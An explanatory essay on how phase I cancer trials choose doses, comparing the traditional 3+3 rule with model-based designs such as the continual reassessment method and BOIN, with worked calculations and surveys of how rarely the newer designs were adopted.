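# Why cancer trials kept the 3+3 dose rule, what the FDA's Project Optimus changed, and what this suggests for AI scaling rules

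## How a phase I cancer trial chooses the next dose

A phase I trial is the first stage of testing a drug in people, and in oncology its main result is the dose that later, larger trials will use. Usually a few dozen patients take the drug in small groups, and the dose rises from one group to the next. For decades most of these trials have used the 3+3 rule, under which investigators treat patients in threes, count the severe side effects, then raise the dose, repeat it or stop. Since 1990 statisticians have offered alternatives that find the right dose more often in simulations, yet the 3+3 rule remained the usual choice. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began Project Optimus to reform how companies choose cancer doses. Companies that build AI systems now write rules for a similar decision, when to stop and test before scaling up further, and those rules are only a few years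 old.

### What the trial has to decide

Patients in these trials usually have advanced cancer that has progressed despite standard treatment. Often nobody has taken the drug before, so investigators have little besides animal data to guide them. Starting too low and raising the dose too slowly gives many patients a dose with no chance of helping them, while raising it too fast injures people. *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009) describes the aim as keeping patients from receiving doses too low to work while preserving safety and enrolling patients quickly.

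Investigators count dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), side effects severe enough to weigh against raising the dose. They define a DLT in the protocol, the trial's written plan, before the first patient enrols. Most definitions use a standard scale that runs from grade 1 (mild) to grade 5 (death), and the review *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, which covers trials from 2020 to 2022, gives grade 3 or higher as the usual threshold. The details vary considerably between trials. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020) describes a stomach cancer trial that counted fever with a dangerously low white-cell count, plus any other grade 3 or 4 toxicity except hair loss. It also describes a trial of the drug rViscumin that counted blood toxicities only from grade 4 and left out nausea, vomiting and fever that doctors could control quickly. The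 same dose of a drug could pass under one of these definitions and fail under the other.

Most protocols also count only what happens in the first cycle or two of treatment, a few weeks in all, because waiting longer would leave the trial idle between groups.

The investigators use the DLTs to work out the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the highest dose at which the share of patients with a DLT stays acceptable. Le Tourneau and colleagues put the usual ceiling between 20% and 33%. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) mentions trials that went as high as 40%. American trials have used MTD for the highest dose at which no more than 33% of patients have a DLT. European and Japanese trials have used it for the lowest dose at which 33% or more do, which is too toxic to recommend, so they have then recommended the level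 below. Both conventions usually lead to the same recommended dose.

Phase I trials look for the highest dose patients can tolerate, the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), because oncologists developed these trials for cytotoxic chemotherapy. Those drugs kill dividing cells, healthy ones included, and oncologists assumed that both benefit and harm rise steadily with dose. On that assumption, the highest safe dose is also the most effective safe dose, so toxicity can stand in for benefit. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) also points out that toxicity in the first cycle shows up at once, while waiting to see whether tumours shrink would make the trial much longer. Many newer drugs act on a particular molecule in the cancer cell and may reach their full effect well below the MTD, so the assumption can fail for them.

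### The 3+3 rule, step by step

Before the trial starts, the investigators fix a list of doses. The lowest is one that animal results suggest is safe. The steps between doses shrink on the way up, typically 100%, then 67%, 50%, 40%, and about 33% from there on. A drug that starts at 10 mg would go to roughly 20, 33, 50, 70 and 93 mg. Jaki and colleagues give the core of the rule as the statistician Barry Storer set it out in 1989:

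1. Treat three patients at the current dose and watch them through the first cycle.
2. If none has a DLT, treat the next three patients at the next dose up.
3. If two or three have a DLT, stop.
4. If exactly one has a DLT, treat three more patients at the same dose. If none of the new three has a DLT, so that the count is one in six, go up. Otherwise stop.

The MTD is then, in most versions, the dose just below the one where the trial stopped.

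In the stomach cancer trial that Burnett and colleagues describe, all patients received a fixed dose of docetaxel together with a rising dose of 5-fluorouracil. The planned 5-fluorouracil doses were 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 mg per square metre of body surface a day. Nobody had a DLT at 250. One patient did at 500, so the investigators treated three more at that dose, and none of them had a DLT. At 750 two patients had DLTs, so the investigators stopped the trial and recommended 500.

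Published versions of the 3+3 rule differ, so two trials could both report using it and make different decisions from the same results in six patients. *An Executable Specification of Oncology Dose-Escalation Protocols with Prolog* (2024), an attempt to write the rule as a computer program, reproduces two descriptions from the literature, and both require six patients at the dose that becomes the MTD. If only three patients have received the dose below the stopping point, investigators must therefore treat three more at that dose. Skånland and Tjønnfjord (2022), in *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies*, give a version in which investigators declare a dose the MTD, rather than escalating, if one of six patients has a DLT. Le Tourneau and colleagues list other related rules, including a "best of five" rule that permits escalation after two DLTs in five patients.

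### Where the rule came from

The 3+3 rule is distantly descended from a method that Dixon and Mood published in 1948, in which an experimenter raises the dose after no response and lowers it after a response. When the response is a harmful effect, a simple scheme of this sort settles around the dose that harms half the subjects. That dose is useful to know in a laboratory but far too high for patients.

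Marvin Schneiderman, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, took up the problem for cancer drugs in the 1960s. In *Mouse to Man*, he rejected the up-and-down approach because it overshoots, and argued that in people one must approach the proper dose from below. He also rejected doubling the step each time, which many physicians thought too likely to end in a jump to a very toxic dose. He preferred steps that shrink, an idea he borrowed from a search method based on the Fibonacci numbers. That method requires the experimenter to name a highest possible dose and a number of steps in advance. The percentages that trials use today keep the shrinking steps without requiring either.

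Schneiderman called the maximum tolerated dose "rather vaguely defined", knew of no guide to how many dose steps to plan, and left open how many patients to treat at each one. He simulated one scheme with three hypothetical patients at a dose and found that it gave biased estimates, but noted that he had not checked whether two or four patients would do better. The scheme also had a different purpose from the later rule, since it weighed the harm of toxicity against the harm of failing to produce a response.

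The earliest printed description of the 3+3 rule that Jaki and colleagues could find is in a chapter by S. K. Carter on how the National Cancer Institute's chemotherapy programme evaluated new drugs. The chapter came out of a clinical pharmacology course held in Brussels in May 1972 and was published in 1973. The rule was already customary when Storer analysed it in a statistics journal in 1989. According to Jaki and colleagues, it was not statistically derived, and as a result no document states what DLT rate it is meant to target.

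### What the rule does, in numbers

The rate it tends to accept is still possible to work out. Suppose the true chance of a DLT at the current dose is p, and one patient's result tells nothing about another's. The trial goes up in two cases:

- None of the first three patients has a DLT. The probability is (1 − p)³.
- Exactly one of the first three has a DLT, which has probability 3p(1 − p)², and then none of the next three does, which has probability (1 − p)³.

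Adding the two gives the chance of escalating:

(1 − p)³ × [1 + 3p(1 − p)²]

Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, derives the same expression and evaluates it at a rate of 30%. Here it is at four rates:

| True DLT rate at the dose | Chance that the trial goes higher |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.17 |

At a dose where 30% of patients have a DLT, about as much as most trials would accept, the 3+3 rule escalates about half the time. At a dose where half of patients have one, it still escalates in about one trial in six. The rule also stops 29% of trials at a dose with a DLT rate of only 20%. The version that Skånland and Tjønnfjord describe is more cautious, since it escalates only if no patient in the first group of three has a DLT. Its chance of escalating is (1 − p)³, where p is the DLT rate, or 0.34 at a rate of 30%.

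A trial has to get through several of these steps. Suppose four doses have true DLT rates of 5%, 12%, 25% and 40%, and the acceptable rate is 25%, so the trial should choose dose 3. Once the trial reaches a dose, its chance of getting past it is 0.97 for dose 1, 0.87 for dose 2 and 0.60 for dose 3. If we multiply the chances for each step and ignore the extra patients some versions add at the lower dose, the trial names dose 3 as the MTD about 35% of the time and dose 2 about 34% of the time. About 15% of trials name dose 1 or find no tolerable dose, and the remaining 16% or so pass dose 4.

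Part of the problem is the small number of patients. Jaki and colleagues calculate that when one patient in three has a DLT, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8% to 90.6%. For two in six, it runs from 4.3% to 77.7%. No rule can extract much information from such counts alone, but the 3+3 rule makes matters worse by using only the count at the current dose and none of the results from lower doses.

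### The continual reassessment method

In *Continual reassessment method* (1990), John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method (CRM), which fits a dose-toxicity curve to the results from every patient so far and uses it to pick the next dose. Designs that work this way are called model-based, and the CRM was the first to become widely known. Its inventors wanted to find the dose with a chosen DLT rate, and to treat patients at the current best estimate of that dose along the way. They had little interest in the exact shape of the curve.

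The investigators first choose a target rate of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), say 25%. They then write down their best guess of the DLT rate at each dose, which statisticians call the skeleton. Next they choose a formula that can raise or lower all the guesses together, and say how likely they think each size of adjustment is. After each group of patients, they use the results to update those probabilities and give the next group the dose whose estimated DLT rate is now closest to the target.

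For example, suppose the starting guesses for the risk of toxicity at four doses are 5%, 12%, 25% and 40%. A common formula, the power model, raises every guess to the same exponent. An exponent of 1 leaves the guesses unchanged, 0.5 means every dose is more toxic than expected (the 25% at dose 3 becomes 50%), and 2 means every dose is safer (the 25% becomes 6.25%). Suppose also that, before the trial, the exponents 0.5, 1 and 2 have weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

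Suppose none of the three patients at dose 1 has a DLT, and none of the three at dose 2. At dose 3, one of the first three patients has a DLT and so does one of the next three, for a total of two in six.

The update multiplies each exponent's prior weight by the probability of these results under that exponent. That probability is (1 − p₁)³ × (1 − p₂)³ × p₃² × (1 − p₃)⁴, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the DLT rates that the exponent implies at the three doses.

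| Exponent | Weight before | Probability of the results | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (more toxic) | 0.25 | 0.00204 | 0.00051 | 0.073 |
| 1 (as guessed) | 0.50 | 0.01155 | 0.00578 | 0.825 |
| 2 (safer) | 0.25 | 0.00287 | 0.00072 | 0.102 |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the three, 0.00700. The new estimate for a dose is the average of its three possible rates, weighted by the values in that column. For dose 3, that is 0.073 × 50% + 0.825 × 25% + 0.102 × 6.25% = 24.9%.

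| Dose | Starting guess | DLTs / patients | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0/3 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 12% | 0/3 | 12.6% |
| 3 | 25% | 2/6 | 24.9% |
| 4 | 40% | none treated | 39.2% |

Under the 3+3 rule, two DLTs in six patients make the investigators abandon dose 3 and select dose 2. Under the CRM they stay at dose 3, because its estimated DLT rate, 24.9%, is almost exactly the target, while the estimate for dose 2 is about half the target. The decisions differ because the CRM uses the results of the six patients at doses 1 and 2 as evidence about dose 3, which the 3+3 rule cannot do. If the drug were as toxic as the exponent of 0.5 implies, the probability that all six would avoid a DLT would be only 13%, compared with 58% if the starting guesses were right.

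The same example shows a weakness of the method. If three of the six patients at dose 3 had suffered a DLT, the estimate would have been 29.8%. That is still nearer to the target than the 16.4% at dose 2, so the calculation would still have chosen dose 3. Only a fourth DLT would have moved the trial down. Most clinicians would balk at staying at a dose after half the patients had a severe reaction. The method is slow to move down here partly because the example is simplified. With only three curves to choose from, no data could push the estimate for dose 3 past 50%. A real CRM puts a continuous prior on the exponent, so the curve can bend by any amount. *A phase I study of docetaxel plus synthetic lycopene*, a prostate cancer trial with a 20% target, used a bell-shaped prior and averaged over two sets of starting guesses. But in real trials too, the starting assumptions count for a lot when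 there are few patients.

The original CRM gave the first patient the dose that investigators believed was closest to the MTD. Le Tourneau and colleagues report that the method met early resistance from clinicians because a wrong model could expose patients to very toxic doses. Later versions start at the lowest dose and never skip an untested level. In the example, the estimates after the two clean groups would have been 18.5% for dose 3 and 31.2% for dose 4. The estimate for dose 4 is slightly closer to 25%, so the unrestricted method would have skipped dose 3. Another safeguard, escalation with overdose control, forbids any dose whose probability of exceeding the MTD is above a set limit, often 25%.

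Wheeler and colleagues warn that starting guesses too close together slow the climb to higher doses, while guesses too far apart make it hard for the trial to settle on one. But they report that a one-parameter model like this one reaches a reliable estimate of the MTD even when its estimates for doses far from it are poor, so the exact shape of the curve does not matter much for finding the MTD.

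In the rViscumin trial, for example, the target DLT rate was 20%. The investigators began with single patients at 10 nanograms per kilogram and raised the dose quickly while it caused little toxicity. The first DLT came in the eleventh patient, at 4,000, and from then on they used the model to choose doses. The trial ended after 37 patients, once there was at least a 90% chance that the next five would all get the same dose. The MTD was 5,600, with an estimated DLT rate of 16%, against 31% for the next dose up, 6,400. During the trial, the investigators had reclassified the first DLT as an ordinary side effect and re-run the calculation. Burnett and colleagues note that without this correction the trial would have selected a lower MTD.

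### Decision tables worked out in advance

The CRM requires a calculation after every group of patients. Model-assisted designs avoid this. *Enhancing Dose Selection in Phase I Cancer Trials* (2024) explains that statisticians use a model to derive the rules for raising and lowering the dose and fix them before the trial begins, so investigators can apply them as easily as the 3+3 rule.

The best known of these designs is BOIN (Bayesian optimal interval). The investigators choose a target rate and two reference rates, one clearly too low and one clearly too high. Cui's example uses a target of 30% and references of 18% and 42%. If the results at the current dose are more probable under a rate of 18% than under 30%, the dose goes up. If they are more probable under 42% than under 30%, it goes down. Otherwise it stays the same. With one DLT in six patients, for example, the probability of that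 particular set of outcomes is 0.067 at a rate of 18% and 0.050 at 30%, so the dose goes up.

Comparing two rates in this way always reduces to a cut-off on the observed share of patients with a DLT. For a target φ and a low reference φ₁, the cut-off for going up is

log[(1 − φ₁) / (1 − φ)] ÷ log[φ(1 − φ₁) / (φ₁(1 − φ))]

and a matching formula with the high reference gives the cut-off for going down. Here they come to 0.236 and 0.359. Nobody at the bedside needs the formula, because the cut-offs turn into a table of whole numbers. Cui gives the rows for three and six patients, and those for nine and twelve follow from the same cut-offs.

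| Patients treated at this dose so far | DLTs: go up | DLTs: stay | DLTs: go down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 6 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| 9 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| 12 | 0 to 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |

For the first six patients at a dose, BOIN gives the same instruction as the 3+3 rule for every count of DLTs except two in six, where the 3+3 rule stops and BOIN adds more patients. The BOIN table also covers more than six patients at a dose, which the 3+3 rule does not. Under BOIN, moving to a lower dose need not end the trial, and the trial can return to the higher dose if the lower one looks safe.

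The table depends on the target, which somebody has to choose. If the target is lowered from 30% to 25%, with the references scaled to match (15% and 35%), the cut-offs fall to 0.197 and 0.298. Two DLTs in six patients, or one in three, now lead to a lower dose. In the CRM example above, the target was also 25% and two of six patients had DLTs, but the trial stayed at dose 3. The results differ because BOIN uses only the count at the current dose, as the 3+3 rule does, while the CRM estimate also used the six patients at lower doses who had no DLTs and the investigators' guess that dose 3 would be about right.

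## What comparisons of the designs found, and how little practice had changed by 2022

Statisticians compare dose-finding designs mainly by simulation. They assign a true DLT rate to each dose of an imaginary drug, then run each design on thousands of simulated trials in which patients' outcomes are drawn at random from those rates. Because they set the rates, they know which dose is right, which nobody knows in a real trial. Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016) compared eleven designs this way in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, measuring how often each design picked the MTD, how many patients it treated at, above and below that dose, and how many DLTs occurred overall.

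### What the simulations found

Jaki and colleagues conclude that the newer, model-based designs find the dose closest to the target more often than the 3+3 rule does, and give far fewer patients a dose that is too high or too low. They put the share of patients treated at the best dose at 35% under the 3+3 rule and 55% under Bayesian adaptive designs, the family that includes the CRM.

In *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies* (2006), O'Quigley and Zohar call the standard design "memoryless" and argue that designs that use data from earlier doses need fewer patients overall and fewer to reach the MTD. O'Quigley co-invented the CRM, so he had a stake in the answer. But Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, most of them oncologists, also describe the simulations as consistently favouring CRM-type designs in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding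 Phase I Trials* (2012). *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* reports that model-assisted designs such as BOIN, which came later, do about as well in simulations as model-based designs and clearly better than the 3+3 rule.

For the four-dose drug in the previous section, the 3+3 rule picks the right dose (dose 3) about 35% of the time. It treats 13 patients on average. About seven of them get dose 1 or 2, between three and four get dose 3, and two get dose 4. So 28% of patients get the right dose and 55% get a lower one.

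The newer designs also often pick the wrong dose. Xu, Zhang and Mu (2022), in *A dose-finding design for phase I clinical trials*, say that current designs select the correct MTD 30% to 80% of the time with 30 patients, depending on the conditions. Some of that error comes from the small number of patients, and no design can remove it. Suppose investigators could learn which of the four doses each of twelve patients would tolerate, and then picked the dose whose DLT rate was closest to 25%. They would still choose dose 3 only about 46% of the time, if they split ties evenly. Investigators in a real trial learn much less, because they mostly try one dose per patient. So with twelve patients, a design could beat the 3+3 rule's 35% on this drug by about ten points at most, unless its starting guesses happened to be good.

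The gap can widen when a trial enrols more people, because a model-based estimate gets more precise with each extra patient, while the 3+3 rule uses at most six patients per dose.

How much a wrong dose harms a drug's chances in later trials depends on how the benefit changes with dose. Suppose dose 2 gives half the benefit of dose 3. A later randomized trial large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting the benefit of dose 3 would have only a 37% chance of detecting that of dose 2. If a better phase I design picked dose 3 instead of dose 2 in ten more programmes out of every hundred, about five more of the hundred would succeed. But if dose 2 works as well as dose 3, picking dose 2 loses no benefit and spares patients some side effects. A simulation that scores designs only on toxicity cannot tell these two cases apart.

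### The safety worry, and the evidence from real trials

Clinicians' early safety objection to the CRM concerned its original version. Jaki and colleagues wrote in 2013 that trials usually used a modified version that starts at the lowest dose, and that statisticians had also written stopping rules for cases where every dose proves too toxic.

There was little evidence from real trials. Le Tourneau and colleagues mention a couple of early comparisons between the CRM and the 3+3 rule, which disagreed about trial length and about how many patients received doses below the MTD. For their own comparison, they collected 84 first-in-human trials, published from 2000 to early 2010, that tested targeted drugs given alone and had reached an MTD. The 3+3 rule was used in 41 trials and a modified CRM in six. Another 35 used accelerated titration, which typically treats single patients and raises the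 dose in large steps, sometimes doubling it, until toxicity appears, then returns to groups of patients and smaller steps.

| Average per trial (dose levels: median) | 3+3 rule (41 trials) | Accelerated titration (35) | Modified CRM (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 44 | 41 | 38 |
| Patients below the MTD | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| Patients above the MTD | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Dose levels tried | 6 | 8 | 10 |
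| MTD as a multiple of the starting dose | 9 | 22 | 30 |

The CRM trials escalated much further from their starting doses, yet they treated about as many patients below the MTD and fewer than half as many above it, the opposite of what clinicians had feared. But there were only six CRM trials, and Le Tourneau and colleagues suspect that investigators choose a faster design when animal results suggest a wide safety margin. If so, the drugs rather than the designs could explain much of the difference. The researchers call their conclusions "only hypothesis-generating". They could not judge whether any trial had found the right dose. They also could not compare how long the trials took, because only 20 of the 84 papers reported this and none of those was about a CRM trial.

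The trials in the 3+3 column treated an average of nine patients above the MTD, and as many as 40. The textbook rule allows at most six, because it stops at the first dose that proves too toxic. In a few of the 84 trials, investigators had lowered the MTD afterwards because DLTs appeared after the official observation period. The published papers did not explain the rest. Simulations test the textbook rule, which some of these investigators evidently did not follow.

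*A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* summarises a later study by van Brummelen and colleagues, which compared 11 model-based trials with 161 rule-based ones. The model-based trials were shorter, needed fewer patients, had a lower percentage of DLTs, and gave fewer patients doses that were probably too low to work. These findings agree with the 2012 comparison and have the same weakness, since nobody assigned the drugs to the designs at random.

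Another approach is to apply a different design to the data from finished 3+3 trials. *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications* cites an analysis of 22 such trials, in which BOIN would have matched the published MTD 64% of the time and the CRM 55%. BOIN would therefore have differed in about eight trials and the CRM in about ten. Nobody knows which answers were better, because the drugs' true DLT rates are unknown. Both designs also had to work with data from patients whose doses the 3+3 rule had assigned, and a newer design would often have given the next group a different dose.

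To find out which of two designs picks the better dose, researchers would need to test the same drug with each design in separate groups of patients, then treat enough people at both recommended doses to compare them. That would take far more patients than a phase I trial has. Simulations avoid this problem by assuming the drug's true dose-toxicity curve, so their results hold for the curves that the statisticians chose. They also don't test whether the toxicity target was the right thing to aim for.

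### The case that the 3+3 rule was good enough

The best argument for the rule is its safety record. Horstmann, McCabe and colleagues, in *Risks and benefits of phase 1 oncology trials, 1991 through 2002*, cite earlier reviews in which 0.5% of patients died from toxicity, a fairly low figure for such ill patients taking such new drugs. Nearly all trials of that era used a fixed rule. But only 4% to 6% of patients in the same reviews responded to treatment, so the rule may have protected people partly by giving many of them too low a dose.

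The 3+3 rule also errs on the side of caution. *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* lists fewer toxicities as a likely advantage of rule-based designs, along with smaller trials in some cases. In theory, a design that stops too early will cause less toxicity than one that aims for a DLT rate of 25%. The 11 model-based trials had the lower percentage of DLTs, but they were a small, unrandomized sample, which probably explains the conflict. An investigator who cares more about avoiding harm in the trial than about getting the dose exactly right could reasonably prefer the 3+3 rule.

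Many trials also never identify an MTD, which is the choice on which the designs are compared. In *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, Li, Zhou and Yan examined where trials published from 2020 to 2022 found their MTDs. They report in the abstract that more than 50% of trials did not reach an MTD, but in the results they give 48.39%. The lower figure matches their tables, in which 105 of 217 trials reached their highest planned dose without it proving too toxic. In another five trials even the lowest dose was too toxic. Including them gives 110 of 217, or 50.7%, which may be the source of the abstract's figure.

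The share of trials that passed the highest dose without identifying an MTD was 44% for the 3+3 and 43% for both the CRM and BOIN, so the design made no visible difference, although there were only 14 CRM trials and seven BOIN trials. The type of drug matters more. Wong (2015) cites a review of more than 450 phase I trials, which identified an MTD for 99% of cytotoxic drugs but only 64% of targeted ones. If a drug causes few severe side effects at any planned dose, every design will keep raising the dose to the highest one.

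Half of the dose-escalation trials that Li and colleagues counted had only two or three dose levels. A model adds little in such trials because there are few other doses to learn from.

These points make the 3+3 rule look adequate for short trials of mild drugs. They do little to justify it in trials with many dose levels and real toxicity, where the rule discards the most information. Li and colleagues go further and write that the 3+3 method "functioned well in the real world". Their review counted designs, patients and DLTs but didn't measure whether trials chose the right dose, so their data neither support nor contradict this opinion.

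### How many trials used the newer designs

*Accelerated Titration Designs*, a document on a US National Cancer Institute website, describes a meeting the institute held with its European counterpart in 1996. One conclusion was that phase I trials should recommend doses for phase II more precisely. A review at about the same time found that few investigators were using the designs statisticians had developed over the previous decade.

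Jaki and colleagues report that, in the first large count, 20 of 1,235 phase I cancer trials (1.6%) from 1991 to 2006 followed a Bayesian design. About 100 publications had examined the statistical properties of such designs, roughly five for every trial that used one.

Chiuzan, Shtaynberger and colleagues (2017) found 1,712 dose-finding trials for 2008 to 2014 in *Dose-finding designs for trials of molecularly targeted agents and immunotherapies*, and 1,591 of them used a fixed rule. *Is more better?*, a study that reused their list, counted 92 model-based trials, or 5.4%, and notes that the search stopped halfway through 2014. In papers from 2012 to 2014, Van Brummelen and colleagues found 11 model-based trials out of 172, or 6.4%. The European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines, in 2006 guidance, and the FDA, in 2011 guidance, had both recommended considering alternatives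 to the 3+3 rule.

*Contemporary dose-escalation methods for early phase studies in the immunotherapeutics era* (Araujo, Oliva and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 856 trials from 2014 to 2019. Only 8% used anything other than a fixed rule (7% used model-based designs and 1% used model-assisted designs), though that share was rising.

Li and colleagues report that 74% of trials from 2020 to 2022 still used the 3+3 rule. They describe 256 trials, and the 74% is 161 of the 218 that raised the dose. Fourteen trials used some form of the CRM. Ten used a model-assisted design, seven of them BOIN and three a similar method called the modified toxicity probability interval (mTPI).

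| Trials published | Number counted | Fixed rule | Model-based | Model-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2006 | 1,235 | 98.4% | 1.6% | not separate |
| 2008–2014 | 1,712 | 92.9% | 5.4% | not separate |
| 2012–2014 | 172 | 93.6% | 6.4% | not separate |
| 2014–2019 | 856 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| 2020–2022 | 218 | 81% (3+3 alone: 74%) | 6.4% | 4.6% |

In the last row, another 7.8% of trials did not state their method. The 81% covers the 3+3 trials and those that used accelerated titration, the "rolling six" (a variant that enrols up to six patients at once) and a few others.

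Model-based designs, which need a fresh calculation after each group of patients, rose from under 2% to about 5% or 6% and then stayed there for a decade. Most of the growth after that came from model-assisted designs, which come as a ready-made table and went from 1% to nearly 5%. The last figure is based on ten trials, so it could easily be off by a couple of points, but model-assisted designs still gained ground.

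Li and colleagues report a larger change, with the 3+3 rule's share falling from 88% to 74%. The 88% comes from an earlier review that covered only trials of drug combinations, while more than half of their own trials tested a single drug. Among their trials that named a method, the 3+3 rule's share is 80%. The change in practice is real but smaller than the fall from 88% to 74% suggests.

Industry sponsorship made little difference either. The 3+3 rule accounted for 73% of industry-sponsored escalation trials and 75% of academic ones, and the newer designs for 12% and 9%.

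### Why the counts disagree

Other reviews give quite different figures. The 3+3 rule was used in only 49% of the 84 first-in-human trials in the 2012 comparison, while Jaki and colleagues cite a share of 96.7% for trials published in 2007 and 2008. Most of the gap disappears when accelerated titration, which is also a fixed rule, is counted with the others. Fixed rules then account for 77 of the 84 trials, or 92%, and the CRM for 7%, which is close to what the large reviews found. The 84 trials were also unusual because all of them tested a new targeted drug alone and all reached an MTD. Teams that expect to raise the dose far above the starting level have more reason to speed up the early steps. The 96.7% figure may also be partly a matter of labels, since another account of the same count gives it as the share for all rule-based designs, not just the 3+3.

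*Evolving or immutable* reviewed 353 dose-escalation trials in solid tumours, found by searching for studies that enrolled patients between 2000 and 2020. Of these, 89% used a fixed rule, including 80.5% that used the 3+3 rule, and 11% used a model. The review counts BOIN and mTPI as model-based, while other reviews class them as model-assisted, so the difference between its 11% and the 7% for 2014 to 2019 is partly one of definition.

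Phillips and Mondal (2022), in *Improving early phase oncology clinical trial design*, found 52 papers on single drugs published between 2007 and the start of 2022. They report that the share using fixed rules fell from 85.7% up to 2011 to 76.5% between then and 2016, and to 71.4% after that. Those percentages fit 12 of 14 papers, 13 of 17 and 15 of 21. With so few papers, the drop could easily be due to chance. Their selection figures also don't add up, since excluding 233 of 275 papers leaves 42, not 52.

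The definition of a single trial also varies. Li and colleagues counted 256 trials in 210 papers because they recorded parallel groups of patients within a study as separate trials, so a paper with several groups on the 3+3 rule counts several times. They also left out 72 papers they could not access, and they note that their period overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which they think reduced the number of cancer trials.

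All of these counts lag behind practice, because investigators fix a trial's design before the first patient enrols and publish the results after it ends. Among the 84 first-in-human trials, those that reported a duration took a median of 27.5 months, not including the time needed for analysis and publication. A paper from 2021 will usually reflect a design chosen in 2018 or earlier. The count for 2020 to 2022 therefore mostly covers designs chosen before the FDA began Project Optimus in 2021.

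## Why investigators preferred a rule they could read and overrule

An investigator running a 3+3 trial can choose the next dose without a computer or a statistician. A nurse can check the decision against the protocol in a minute, and a doctor can explain it to a patient in a sentence, such as "Three people took the dose below this one, and none of them had a serious side effect."

The CRM also gives a definite answer, but few people on a ward could reproduce it. To check the 24.9% that kept the worked example at dose 3, a colleague would need the starting guesses, the formula, the prior weights and the results of all twelve patients. Most doctors would have to take the figure on trust. In *Dose transition pathways*, Yap, Billingham and colleagues (2015) write that trial staff get the impression that recommendations come from a "black-box", which compares badly with the simple rules of a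 3+3 trial. One of those colleagues, O'Quigley, co-invented the CRM, so the paper was not written by opponents of the method. Yap, Craddock and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation of adaptive dose-finding designs in two early phase haematological trials*, had already found it hard to explain to clinicians why they should accept so much extra complexity.

Jaki and colleagues graded the types of design on practical and statistical criteria. Fixed rules got "good" for how easy they are to explain without technical language, and model-based designs got "poor". The grades were reversed for reliably reaching the right dose.

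An investigator could easily follow the 3+3 rule and explain every decision in a trial without knowing how often such trials end at the wrong dose. *Target toxicity design for phase I dose finding* (2021) calls the rule transparent but notes that nobody can tell how it performs without intensive simulation. Wheeler and colleagues add that, because the rule has no stated target, the true risk at the chosen dose may be far from what investigators would accept.

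### What a table made in advance can answer

Yap and colleagues propose the dose transition pathway as a remedy. Before the trial starts, or before the next group of patients enrols, statisticians run the model on every result the group could produce and list the dose it would recommend for each. The table below lists these doses for the worked example, when nobody has had a DLT at dose 1 or 2 and three patients are about to take dose 3. The target is still 25%.

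| DLTs among the three patients at dose 3 | Estimated DLT rate at dose 3 | Next dose under the CRM | Under the 3+3 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0% | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 22.6% | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 29.6% | 3 | Stop and choose dose 2 |
| 3 | 36.6% | 2 | Stop and choose dose 2 |

A clinician can read this table as easily as the 3+3 rule, and would probably object to the third row, where the trial stays at dose 3 after two of three patients have had severe reactions. Before anyone is at risk, the statisticians can respond by changing the starting assumptions or adding a rule that forbids repeating a dose after two DLTs in three patients.

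A team can print the table of pathways for the next group or two but not for a whole trial. Each group of three can have four results (no DLTs, one, two or three), so three groups can produce up to 64 sequences and ten groups more than a million. BOIN's rules fit on one page because its decisions depend only on the count at the current dose.

A table also shows what the model will recommend without showing why. *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial* gives an example from a design that weighs tumour response as well as toxicity. Three patients have taken dose 3 and all had toxicity, so the next three take dose 2. If those three have neither a response nor toxicity, the model recommends going back up to dose 3. If all three respond without toxicity, it recommends going down to dose 1. Both recommendations are plausible, since dose 2 looks too weak in the first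 case and a lower dose might be enough in the second. But few doctors would arrive at either unaided, and the trial team concede that the advice "can sometimes seem counter-intuitive". They still used the tables often at dose meetings, mainly to see which results would change the dose or stop the trial.

Precomputed tables let investigators predict and check a recommendation, but they do much less to help staff on the ward understand it. Being able to predict and check recommendations seems to have mattered, because most of the recent growth in newer designs came from those with ready-made tables.

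### What investigators told a survey

In December 2014 the statistics group of the UK's National Institute for Health Research held an open meeting on how to promote model-based designs. *Addressing the barriers to implementing model based designs in dose escalation studies* (Cornelius and Bond, 2015) reports that two working groups followed, one of which looked at the barriers to using these designs.

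Victoria Cornelius then took part in the main survey on the subject. Love, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials*, approached 200 people:

- 62 clinical academics who worked with the drug company AstraZeneca, of whom 14 replied;
- 45 chief investigators, the doctors in charge of trials, whose trials a committee of the charity Cancer Research UK had approved, of whom 22 replied;
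- 93 people who had registered for a workshop on dose-finding studies at a 2015 conference on trial methods, of whom 43 replied.

The survey received 79 replies, a response rate of 40%. Thirty-one came from chief investigators and 30 from statisticians. The researchers listed possible barriers and counted each as a barrier for any respondent who agreed with it or said it always or often applied.

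The barrier respondents chose most often was lack of training in the alternatives (57%), followed by chief investigators' preference for the 3+3 rule (53%) and limited resources for designing a study before it is funded (50%). Many also chose the short time available to design a study and the lack of chances to apply what they had learned. Love and colleagues concluded that no single barrier stood out.

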